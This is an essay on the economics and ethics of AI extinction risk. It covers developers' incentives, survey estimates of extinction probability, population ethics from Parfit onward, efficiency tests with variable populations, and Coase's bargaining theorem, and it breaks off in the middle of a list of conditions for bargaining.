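# Future Generations and the Unpriced Cost of AI Extinction Risk

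## The cost of extinction and the people who would bear it

Human extinction means the death of all humans, with no later generations. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most advanced systems, also signed it, and both companies kept building. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls this paradoxical. A fairly ordinary economic explanation is that most of the loss would fall on other people, most of whom do not exist yet.

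If a developer releases a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone, it risks its own assets, the lives of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and every life that would have come later. Counting only people now alive, the expected death toll is 80 million. Yet beyond its own assets, the developer is accountable for almost none of this, because it keeps the revenue and pays nothing for the risk if people survive, and no one would be left to seek compensation after an extinction.

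### Private cost and social cost

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it, and that the decision-maker does not pay for or get paid for. Suppose an evening's fire in a wood stove costs a household $5 in wood and does $8 of harm to the neighbours through smoke. The private cost, which the household bears, is $5. The social cost, which includes the harm to the neighbours, is $13. If the warmth is worth $9 to the household, it will light the fire, even though this leaves the household and its neighbours $4 worse off overall.

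The neighbours could fix this by paying the household $6 not to use the stove. The household would give up a net benefit of $4 and receive $6, while the neighbours would pay $6 and avoid $8 of harm. Economists call this a Pareto improvement because someone gains and no one loses. The deal is possible only if the neighbours are there to make the offer.

Katja Grace applied the same reasoning to AI in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022). In one of her examples, a person must either deploy the largest model yet or call off the project, and sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Calling it off would badly damage their career. They care a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than a tenth of their career, so they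 deploy. Stopping would be the better choice for them only if they valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as their career. They have even less reason to stop if they expect a rival to deploy the same kind of system anyway.

So a person can sincerely fear extinction and still help bring it closer, which resolves much of Klainerman's paradox. But Grace's page is an argument about incentives and contains no evidence of how developers actually decide. Developers also bear some of the risk themselves, because their staff and the staff's families would die with everyone else. That gives the staff a private reason to be careful.

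Governments compare risks of death with money by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people will each pay $1,000 for a safety feature that lowers their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. Together, 10,000 such people pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. The life saved is called "statistical" because nobody can say whose it is. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for their life.

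The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated to March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. About $10 million is a round number for US policy. At that rate, an executive would accept a 1% risk of death for $100,000, which is little compared with the fortunes managers can make at a leading AI company. The calculation is rough, because the estimates come from choices about risks far smaller than 1%, and rich people pay more for safety than average earners do. Even so, fear for one's own life is a weak deterrent when the potential gain is large.

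### How likely researchers think it is

Estimates of the probability of extinction are matters of opinion, and they differ enormously. AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in late 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The survey used four versions of the question, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Kauk also notes that estimates from superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and experts in the field differ by about a factor of ten. Prominent individuals differ even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, September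 2026) lists estimates of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thought doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Hinton added that anyone who gives such numbers is making "a wild guess".

More recent polls do not replace these figures, because they measured other things. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a survey want to slow or stop frontier AI development, which is a view about policy. In a study of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, the estimate for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 was 21.5%. But International Business Times' *Scientists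 Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) explains that "catastrophic" there covers harm on the scale of a million deaths, or about one in 8,000 people alive.

The 2023 medians may be too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking researchers about extinction invites them to take it seriously. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, when a University College London team asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worries them most, they mostly named other things. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can put 5% on extinction and still worry more about fraud or surveillance next year. The wording of the 2023 question is a stronger reason for doubt. A respondent who expects humans to survive under the permanent control of machines would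 count towards the 5%, so the figure for extinction alone should be lower. The 1% in the developer's example is below the survey medians, but many informed people would still call it too high.

### Why extinction differs from a disaster with survivors

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argued in the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026 that extinction is different in kind from a very large accident. Multiplying a probability by 8 billion deaths leaves out that difference. The text of the lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), begins by observing that economists study shocks that end in recovery. Recessions pass and countries rebuild after wars, but extinction leaves no later generation to repair anything.

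Leigh expresses the difference with a standard sum of welfare over time, to which he adds a term for survival:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(cₜ) · Sₜ dt

W is total welfare, and t is time in years from now. cₜ is consumption at time t, meaning the goods and services people use, and u converts consumption into wellbeing. The factor e^(−ρt) gives later wellbeing less weight, where ρ (rho) is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less than the same benefit now. The integral adds up all future time, and E averages over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 from extinction onward.

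In an ordinary disaster, cₜ drops for some years and then recovers, while Sₜ stays at 1. Extinction sets Sₜ to 0 permanently, which multiplies everything after it by zero. To show how much this matters, we can assume that wellbeing stays at today's level forever unless something goes wrong, and measure losses in years of today's wellbeing.

| Event | Loss if ρ = 1% | Loss if ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
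| Ten years at half of today's wellbeing, then full recovery | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Extinction now | 100 | 1,000 |
| A 1% chance of extinction now | 1 | 10 |

A decade-long disaster costs about the same at either discount rate because it ends soon, but the cost of extinction depends almost entirely on how much the distant future counts. At the lower rate, a 1% chance of extinction is worse than a disaster that is certain to happen.

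The formula has no term for the number of people, so if cₜ means consumption per head, a plague that killed half of humanity and left the survivors as rich as before would barely change the result. Leigh points to work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who value lost lives alongside lost output and find much larger losses from disasters. The formula also includes the centuries after everyone now alive has died, so using it assumes that wellbeing in those centuries counts. If the sum instead covered only the remaining lives of people alive today, perhaps forty years on average, extinction would mean losing at most 40 years of wellbeing. A 1% chance of extinction would then be an expected loss of at most 0.4 years, far less than the loss from the terrible decade.

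### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit had put the same issue without any mathematics in the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a book that, as The New York Review of Books recounts, launched the field of population ethics. Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

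Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit asked which difference is greater. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was very much greater, and that destroying mankind would therefore be "much worse than most people think", as quoted in Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*. The surviving 1% could in time rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion more.

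With today's population, the war that leaves 1% alive kills 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone adds 80 million deaths. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. A life never started is then no loss, and the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as large as the step from that war to extinction. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so additional happy lives count as a gain. If the survivors' descendants eventually return to a population of 8 billion and each live for 80 years, 100 million people are born each year. Over the first thousand years after recovery, a tiny part of the future Parfit had in mind, that makes 100 billion people, more than twelve times the number killed in the 99% war.

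Parfit pointed out that people who care little about the sum of happiness may still agree with his ranking of extinction as by far the worst outcome, because it would also end science, art and moral progress.

Stefan Schubert and colleagues at Oxford later put the comparison to 1,251 members of the British public. In the basic version, the catastrophe killed 80% of people rather than 99%. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Most also thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater than the difference between 80% dying and extinction, much as Parfit had predicted. The result can't show which answer is right, but it suggests that voters and executives who follow their first intuitions will treat extinction as only somewhat worse than a catastrophe that kills most people.

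### People with no one to speak for them

Leigh's lecture connects these lost generations to the wood stove. Future people, meaning those who will be born if humanity survives, have a large stake in what AI developers do now. Leigh says they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue, or pay anyone today to protect them. He calls them "unrepresented stakeholders", whose interests enter policy only through the values of people now alive. He writes the result as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort put into reducing the risk. The marginal social benefit of that effort exceeds the marginal private benefit to whoever makes it, so people do too little of it.

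For Leigh, the unborn are unrepresented stakeholders if we give weight to the value of future generations, which he identifies with taking the total view over the person-affecting one. He grants that on a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but harms nobody else, because the people who would have followed are merely possible people who never come into existence.

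Leaving future generations out of the calculation would not close the gap between private and social benefit. Leigh lists other causes that involve only people alive today. A country that makes AI safer also protects every other country, so each has a reason to wait for the rest to pay. Companies profit from more capable systems, while much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals and strangers. Politicians get little credit for preventing a catastrophe. Leigh also cites work by the economist Charles Jones in which large spending on AI safety pays for itself even when future generations are given no value. The size of the gap still depends on the moral question of whether people who never live should count.

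Leigh finds it "hard to believe" that additional lives worth living have no moral value. He appeals to the way people talk about being good ancestors and dream about their great-great-grandchildren. These attitudes are suggestive, but they do not establish the total view. A person who wants to be a good ancestor can want life to go well for whatever descendants there are without thinking that having no descendants would be a loss to anyone.

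## Whether people who never exist can be victims

Leigh can call the unborn "unrepresented stakeholders" only if there is someone to represent. The wood stove's victims are the neighbours, but after an extinction no later generation is around to be in their position. A sceptic can turn this into an argument:

1. An externality needs someone whom the decision makes worse off.
2. To be worse off is to fare worse than one otherwise would have.
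3. A person who never exists fares neither well nor badly.
4. So extinction makes no unborn person worse off, and imposes no externality on them.

The argument excludes only later generations from the loss, so the deaths of living people still count. Philosophers have attacked all three of its premises, and both the nature and the size of the loss depend heavily on which one they reject.

### Worse lives and missing lives

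Suppose an AI product ruins so much farmland that people in 2200 are poor and often ill. They exist, and they can say what is wrong with their lives. If the product instead kills everyone in 2030, nobody is alive in 2200. Parfit noticed that the sceptic's argument threatens the claim that the poor and ill people are victims, even though it seems to threaten only the same claim about people who never exist.

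The difficulty is the non-identity problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces through a series of cases. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who conceive a month later have a different child. In one of Parfit's cases, a fourteen-year-old girl has a baby and, because she is so young, gives it a bad start in life. She could have waited several years and given a child a better start, but it would have been a different child, from a different egg. If the child she had has a life worth living, it is hard to say how her decision made that child worse off.

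Public policy does the same on a larger scale. In Parfit's depletion case, a community uses up its natural resources. For two centuries people live slightly better than they would have under conservation, then quality of life falls a long way. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they conceive, so after two centuries it has produced a different set of people. If wellbeing by then is 50 under depletion and would have been 80 under conservation, nobody living at 50 can complain of having missed 80, because they would not exist under conservation.

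Anyone who thinks that a choice can be wrong only if it is bad for someone must then conclude that depletion is not wrong. Most philosophers find that conclusion incredible. David Boonin accepts it. He suggests that our intuitions mislead us because low wellbeing is normally a sign that someone has been made worse off, and we forget that these cases are exceptions. The encyclopedia's reply is that people who keep this firmly in mind still think depletion is wrong.

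Other philosophers accept that there are victims but reject the second premise, that a victim must fare worse than they otherwise would have. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who take $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none. Many people would still say the couple wronged this child. If so, a choice can wrong people without making them worse off, and the people living at 50 may have a complaint after all.

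This reply does not apply to people who never exist. The objection in the enslaved child's case is to the bad condition the child is in, and a person who never exists is in no condition at all. Another solution holds that we should bring a better-off person into existence in place of a worse-off one whenever we can swap them one for one. That explains why the girl should wait, but it does not cover extinction, which does not replace one person with another. So the depletion case does not settle the question about extinction. One can consistently believe that any people who live in 2200 should live well, and have no view on whether there should be people in 2200.

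The two problems overlap if extinction comes slowly. Suppose a developer releases a system in 2030 that kills everyone in 2050. The teenagers who die in 2050 did not exist when the system was released. If the release changed daily life enough to alter when their parents conceived, they owe their existence to it. On a strict person-affecting view, the release did not make them worse off, even though it killed them at fifteen. That seems absurd, which is a reason to doubt the strict view even if we set aside the generations that would never exist.

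### Can existence benefit anyone?

The premise that a person who never exists fares neither well nor badly looks like the safest of the three. David Heyd defends it without compromise, arguing that it makes no sense to compare how someone fares in a life with how they fare in a world without them, because in that world there is nothing to compare. His argument applies even to dreadful lives. If a couple knowingly conceive a child who will suffer from birth to death, Heyd must say that they have not made the child worse off. He accepts that their choice is not morally wrong, but he does not call it permissible either, and puts such choices outside ordinary ethics. Boonin is more cautious and excuses only choices that create lives worth having.

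Most people think that such a child would have been better off never existing. If that comparison makes sense, it is hard to see why a happy person can't be better off for existing. In later work, Parfit proposed that one outcome is in one way better than another if it benefits people more in total. If starting a good life counts as a benefit, extinction would prevent billions of benefits by preventing billions of good lives.

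But even if people benefit from existing, those who never exist do not necessarily lose anything. On the encyclopedia's careful version of the person-affecting idea, a future is worse than another only if it is bad for someone who does or will exist in it. Nobody from the missing generations exists in the extinction future, so on this view their absence does not make it worse, even if they would have been lucky to be alive. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), by contrast, argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that merely possible people could have claims to exist. If they are right, people who never exist are victims in the full sense. However, their position awkwardly implies that every couple who stop at two children deny the claims of an enormous number of possible people, and we don't ordinarily think such couples owe those people a justification.

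### The total view and what it costs

It may be easier to give up the idea that every cost needs a victim. On the total view, an outcome's value is simply the sum of the wellbeing in it:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

where N is the number of people who ever live in that outcome and each w is one person's lifetime wellbeing. Zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Nothing in the sum depends on who the people are. Conservation beats depletion because 80 is more than 50, and the girl should wait because her later child would have a better life. Extinction is bad because it removes a vast number of positive terms. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that each additional good life adds the same amount however many people there already are.

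The total view also treats happiness and misery alike. Almost everyone agrees that it is bad to create a life of unrelieved suffering, even though doing so makes no existing person worse off. On the total view, this is because suffering is bad wherever it occurs, and happiness is likewise good wherever it occurs.

The total view leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A world of 10 billion people with excellent lives, each at a wellbeing of 100, has a total wellbeing of 1 trillion. A world of 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each at 1, has a total of 2 trillion, so on the total view it is the better world. Parfit pictured lives that contain no suffering but nothing to enjoy except "muzak and potatoes". Most philosophers have agreed with him that no number of such lives could be better than the 10 billion excellent ones. A minority reply that the conclusion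 is less repugnant than it sounds, or that nearly every credible theory leads to some form of it.

One way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to count a life as a gain only if its wellbeing is above some critical level. If that level is 20, each excellent life at 100 adds 80 and each barely worthwhile life at 1 subtracts 19, so the smaller, happier world ranks higher. But adding 100 people at 10, whose lives are worth living, then subtracts 1,000, while adding ten people at −10, whose lives are not, subtracts only 300. Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion, because it ranks adding the ten miserable people above adding the 100. Ranking worlds by average wellbeing instead would rule out creating a very happy child if everyone else were even happier.

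Much of this matters less for extinction than it first seems, because the repugnant conclusion is about trading quality of life for numbers of people, and avoiding extinction need not involve that trade. If the critical level is 20 and future lives have a welfare of 80, extinction still loses 60 for every missing person, three-quarters of the loss on the total view. Rejecting the total view because of the repugnant conclusion therefore does not show that missing lives count for nothing.

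Mogensen describes one way the trade could return. A sum of wellbeing should presumably include animals, and people displace them, so more humans may not mean more wellbeing. Wild land vertebrates declined in number by 28% on average over four decades, and marine ones by 22%. If wild animals' lives are barely worth living, and if many more of them would live on an Earth without humans, then human survival means fewer, better lives instead of many poor ones. The total view might then favour the animals. Mogensen doesn't claim that it does, and each step is open to dispute. Many wild animals may have lives not worth living, and only a technological civilisation could protect the biosphere when the Sun brightens in about a billion years.

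### Neutrality about happy lives

The opposing intuition is at least as common. Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of "making people happy" but "neutral" about "making happy people". When a couple decide against having children, nobody mourns for the sake of the child they might have had. Jeff McMahan discusses parents who could have a third child, who would be very happy but would seriously burden the two they already have. On a person-affecting view, the parents have a reason to protect their existing children, and the happiness the third child would have had gives them no opposing reason to have that child. On this view, wellbeing matters because it matters to the people who have it, so nobody misses out on it in a world without people.

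The law mostly works this way. In "wrongful life" suits, a child with a genetic disorder sues medical staff for failing to warn the parents or to test before conception. Most courts reject the claim, because without the negligence the parents would have had a different child. (Whether anyone may sue on behalf of future generations is a separate question about legal standing.)

Few defenders are neutral about miserable lives, however. They usually hold the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Nils Holtug drew the alarming conclusion that, on this view, it would be better for humanity to die out. If humanity continues, some of the billions of people to come will surely be miserable. Their misery counts against continuing, and everyone else's happiness doesn't count in its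 favor.

Mogensen thinks Holtug's inference fails, and the explanation begins with an objection to neutrality by the philosopher John Broome. It compares outcomes that contain either one person or two. The numbers are lifetime wellbeing:

| Outcome | Existing person | Added person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | never exists |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 |

"Neutral" can't mean "equally good". If it did, outcomes 2 and 3 would each be exactly as good as outcome 1, because each adds a worthwhile life to outcome 1 and changes nothing else. They would then be exactly as good as each other. But outcome 3 is better than outcome 2 for the added person and worse for nobody, so it is surely the better outcome.

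Defenders can say instead that adding a life makes the outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equal. That blocks the chain of equalities, but it implies that a supposedly neutral change can cancel out a bad one. Outcome 5 is better than outcome 4, since the same two people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. By neutrality, outcome 4 is not worse than outcome 1, so outcome 5 is not worse than outcome 1 either. Yet outcome 5 differs from outcome 1 only in that the existing person loses a unit of wellbeing, which is bad, and a new person lives, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and takes its greediness as a reason to reject neutrality altogether.

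Several philosophers, including Johann Frick, would rather give up the assumption that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. Without it, Holtug's argument fails, because happy lives can cancel the badness of miserable ones. A future with a few miserable lives and very many happy ones then need not be worse than no future.

David Benatar's case against having children has the same gap. Benatar holds that the pains in a life count against starting it but the pleasures don't count in favour, so anyone whose life contains any suffering would have been better off never existing. But he also accepts that a life with mild pleasure and no pain, say 1 in each of two periods, is no worse than never existing. A life with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second seems better than that painless life. If so, it can't be worse than never existing either, even though it contains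 pain.

The greed of neutrality can cancel gains too. Outcome 2 is better than outcome 6, again because the total is higher and the shares are equal. By neutrality, outcome 2 is not better than outcome 1, so outcome 6 can't be better than outcome 1 either, even though the existing person has gained a unit. Mogensen concludes that people who accept the asymmetry will struggle to show that humanity's survival is desirable, even if it has other benefits, because adding happy lives could cancel those benefits as well.

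The result is even stranger when applied to a catastrophe that kills people. Let outcome 1 be extinction and outcome 6 be survival, in which the existing person gains a unit by not being killed and has one successor. Survival is then not better than extinction, even though the only person who exists in both outcomes is better off surviving. The successor in this example has a poor life. For well-off successors, the same result requires the further assumption that enough small gains to them would outweigh the loss to the living. Even so, someone who adopted neutrality to put living people first would not expect it to cancel out those people's interest in staying alive.

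Frick has since proposed that whether one outcome is better than another can depend on which other outcomes are available. Outcome 1 can then be better than outcome 5 when they are the only two options, which breaks the chain of comparisons. Mogensen objects that the outcomes might come about naturally, without anyone choosing, and that it would be odd for their ranking to change because someone had a choice. A simpler response is to give potential people's happiness no weight at any stage and consider only how existing people fare. This protects existing people, but it brings back the depletion case in full.

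### Extinction as a loss without victims

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity lasts. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which Frick favours, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake. People often think this about natural wonders and great works of art. Burning the last copy of a great symphony is bad even if nobody would have listened to it again, and we don't need a victim to explain why.

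The view that the value belongs to humanity as a whole accounts well for the feeling that the end of humanity would be a special kind of loss, and it creates no duty to have as many children as possible. It gives much less guidance on how large the loss would be, because the value does not obviously double when the population doubles or when our history runs twice as long. The view also depends on what humanity is, and Finneron-Burns (2024) observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways without clear agreement. A few thousand survivors living as hunter-gatherers would preserve the value if it lies in the biological species, but they might not if it lies in art, science and moral life.

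Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people care about today depends on there being people after them, so we can lead lives full of value only if humanity survives. A researcher may spend decades on a treatment that will not reach patients until after her death, and her work loses most of its point if there will be no patients. On this account, a threat to posterity harms people who exist now. It is an ordinary externality, with victims who can be asked what they would pay to avoid it. But the size of the harm is limited by how much living people care about posterity. The harm is also clearest when people know that the end is coming. A sudden extinction would leave nobody time to find their work pointless, although it would still defeat the purpose of the work.

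Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also asks what would make extinction wrong. She uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably object to the principles that allow it. She considers four possible reasons: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer or die, and they would suffer psychologically. She argues that only the last two make extinction wrong, because only they give someone grounds to object. On this view, if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody minded, the resulting extinction would wrong no one. Killing 8 billion people would still be as wrong as anything could be, because of the harm to those 8 billion people.

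Jonathan Bennett took a more modest view in 1978, writing that humanity's great adventure seemed worth continuing but attributing this to personal preference rather than principle. Somebody who can't accept either the total view or Frick's account may take the same position. It is a weak basis for public policy but has some force, since governments routinely spend money on what their citizens happen to value.

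### Two tests of efficiency

Economists ran into the same problem with the test for a Pareto improvement, which the neighbours' deal over the stove passed. The test requires the same people to exist in both outcomes, so when a decision changes who will be born, it is unclear what it means for nobody to lose. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, proposed two replacements, which differ in how they treat people who are not born.

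Write U_i(x) for how well person i fares in outcome x. An outcome x is A-efficient if no achievable alternative y satisfies both of these conditions:

- U_i(y) ≥ U_i(x) for everyone who is alive in both outcomes
- U_i(y) > U_i(x) for at least one of them

P-efficiency has the same two conditions, but i ranges over all potential people. U_i must therefore be defined for everyone who could be born, even in outcomes where they never live. Economists say that one outcome A-dominates or P-dominates another when it is better under the corresponding conditions.

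In one thought experiment, a community consists of two adults who would ordinarily have two children. A new technology would make the adults richer but leave them sterile. The technology kills nobody, so the case isolates the question of whether the children who would never exist are victims.

| Outcome | Each adult | Each child |
|---|---|---|
| No technology | 10 | 8 |
| Technology | 12 | never born |
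| No technology, and each child later pays an adult 3 | 13 | 5 |

Only the adults are alive in both of the first two rows, and each gains 2 from the technology. Under the A-test, the technology therefore A-dominates doing without it. The test treats the last generation's comfort as a pure improvement and gives no weight to the end of the community.

The P-test requires a value for children who are never born. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2013), in *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility*, assume that everyone prefers being alive to not being born. If we set the value of not being born at 0, the technology takes each child from 8 to 0, so using it no longer dominates doing without it. Doing without it does not dominate either, because each adult would lose 2. P-efficiency therefore doesn't rule out the technology, but it doesn't count it as an improvement.

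The third row shows what would happen if each child could promise 3 to an adult. The adults would have 13 and would turn the technology down, and the children would live at 5. This outcome is better than the technology by both tests. The promise is equivalent to the neighbours' $6, but the children who would have to make it don't exist when the adults decide.

The A-test can also count against extinction when the living would suffer from it. In Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's simplest example, people can work only when young, raising children is costly, and parents have no claim on what their children earn, so nobody has children. Once everyone is old, there are no workers, output is zero, and everyone is miserable. If parents had a right to part of their children's wages, they would have children and be better off. The A-test counts against the childless outcome only because the old are worse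 off.

The result in the sterility example depended heavily on assigning 0 to the unborn. Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth*, suggests treating this number as a threshold, the least wellbeing a new person must have for their arrival not to make society worse. It would then no longer represent how well the unborn fare, which nobody could observe. If the threshold is 9, the result reverses. The children would have lived at 8, so never being born counts as a gain of 1 for each of them, and the technology P-dominates doing without it.

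The number is therefore a moral judgement of the kind that separates the total view from the critical-level view. The A-test also contains such a judgement. Pérez-Nievas points out that under the A-test, adding a person who affects nobody else leaves social welfare unchanged, whatever that person's life is like. Under the P-test with Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's assumption, it always counts as a gain. Both tests can produce unappealing results. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt find that if parents value children only as a consumption good, the only equilibrium that is efficient under either test is one in which the first old generation takes all its children's income. Other economists have shown that with fixed resources, both tests push an economy towards Malthusian stagnation, with many people living in poverty.

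Pérez-Nievas proposes that the threshold for an unborn person be at least as high as the wellbeing of living members of the same generation. This rule sensibly guards against creating an underclass, but it sets no threshold in the case of extinction, where the unborn person's generation has no living members.

### Broome's constrained efficiency

Broome, in *Efficiency and future generations*, asks how much of the standard economics of externalities still holds when policy can change who exists. According to the standard theory, a Pareto improvement is possible wherever there is an externality, so even climate change could be corrected without a sacrifice from anyone. But most victims of climate change are not yet born, and who they will be depends on what we do about it.

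Broome first tries to repair the Pareto test by specifying whose preferences count, either those of the people who exist in the new outcome or those of the people who exist in the old one. With the sterility technology, only the two adults exist, and both prefer it, so the first test counts it as an improvement. The second test does not, because the people who exist without the technology include the children, who presumably prefer the world they are in.

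Counting only people who exist in both outcomes, as the A-test does, causes a worse problem. Consider three people and three outcomes, where each person prefers a good life to a modest one:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | modest | good | never exists |
| Y | never exists | modest | good |
| Z | good | never exists | modest |

Only person 2 exists in both X and Y, and she does better in X, so X beats Y. Only person 3 exists in both Y and Z, and does better in Y, so Y beats Z. Only person 1 exists in both Z and X, and does better in Z, so Z beats X. A community that accepted each improvement as it came would move from Z to Y to X and back to Z, so nobody can use this test to decide which outcome to aim for.

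The theory still fails if it compares wellbeing instead of preferences. We could pair each person in one outcome with a person in the other and check whether somebody in each pair does better. This method works when the outcomes contain different people, but only if they contain the same number of people, and extinction leaves nobody to pair with. To compare populations of different sizes, we would need a full theory of how much a larger population is worth. Broome notes that philosophers lack even a basic consensus on that after decades of work.

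Broome therefore compares the goods that future people receive rather than how well off they are. One outcome "constrained dominates" another if at least one present person prefers it and none prefers the other. The goods that future people consume in it, taken together, must also be at least as beneficial as the goods that future people consume in the other. Present people may do what they like for themselves provided that they don't worsen what they leave behind. Constrained dominance never forms a cycle, and it preserves the central lesson that where an externality harms both present and later people, present people can do better for themselves without leaving future people a worse collection of goods.

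Broome openly acknowledges a drawback of the rule. It concerns the total, regardless of how many people share it, so a policy could pass even if every future person would be worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived, because there would be more of them.

He developed the rule for climate change, but we can apply it to extinction. The sterility technology does not constrained dominate doing without it, since future people would have consumed something and now consume nothing. That is a better result than the A-test gave, and it requires no guess about how the unborn fare. But doing without the technology does not dominate using it either, because the adults would be worse off. The rule's indifference to numbers is also a drawback. It protects total future consumption, and protects people only because someone must be there to consume. It would be fully satisfied by a thousand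 very rich descendants who consumed as much as 10 billion people would have.

### What "externality" can mean

In the strict sense, an externality is a cost that falls on other people. Whether generations that never exist can bear such a cost depends on whether merely possible people can have claims or lose by never existing. Beard and Kaczmarek leave that possibility open, while Heyd rules it out. In a looser sense, an externality is any social loss that the decision-maker does not bear. The total view and Frick's account both imply such a loss without identifying anyone who suffers it.

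Counting people who never exist as victims greatly increases the expected harm from the developer's 1% extinction risk. That risk means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. At 100 million births a year, it also means an expected 1 billion lives never lived over the next thousand years.

| View | What the missing generations add to the 80 million expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Strict person-affecting view | Nothing |
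| Asymmetry | Nothing for happy lives; the misery that extinction prevents may even count in its favour |
| Total view | The wellbeing of 1 billion lives |
| Critical-level view | The same lives, each counted only for its wellbeing above the level |
| Frick's final value of humanity | A 1% chance of losing something irreplaceable, with no figure per life |
| Scheffler's stake in posterity | A loss to people now alive, as large as their concern for those who come after |

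Nick Bostrom's 2026 calculation of how much risk is worth taking for people now alive belongs in the first row. On the total view, an economist could in principle also charge the developer for the missing wellbeing, since a tax on smoke works even if the neighbours never receive the money. But she could not find the right price in the usual way, by asking the people affected what they would pay to avoid the harm.

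## Why future people cannot bargain with AI developers

The neighbours' $6 offer over the wood stove illustrates a general result. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) showed that such deals can achieve a lot but depend heavily on certain conditions, which future people cannot meet.

### Coase's result

Suppose a factory gains 60 a year from a process whose smoke costs a neighbour 100. If the neighbour has a legal right to clean air, the factory must buy permission. It would pay at most 60 and the neighbour would want at least 100, so they make no deal and the process stops. If the factory has the right to pollute, the neighbour can offer it 80 to stop. The factory prefers 80 to 60, and the neighbour would rather pay 80 than lose 100, so the process stops again, and the legal right affects only who ends up richer.

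Coase's example was a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a farmer's land, where a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, so keeping the steer means giving up that payment. Either way, he keeps it only if it earns at least $3 more than its other costs. Coase also rejected treating one side as the culprit. The factory's smoke costs the neighbour 100, but stopping the factory costs its owner 60, and the economic problem is to avoid the greater harm. Stopping an AI developer would also harm people, including patients who would have benefited from its system.

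Other economists turned this into the Coase theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) defends a version in which rational parties who can bargain for free will use resources efficiently however the law first distributes the rights. Medema adds that Coase himself regarded free bargaining as little more than a convenient fiction, and spent most of his article on what happens when bargaining is costly. If the neighbour in the first example must spend 50 on finding the owner, negotiating and checking compliance, a deal that can save at most 40 is not worth making. The law then decides the outcome, because the process continues if the factory has the right to pollute and stops if the neighbour has the right to clean air.

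A successful bargain therefore needs several things:

- The parties exist and can find each other.
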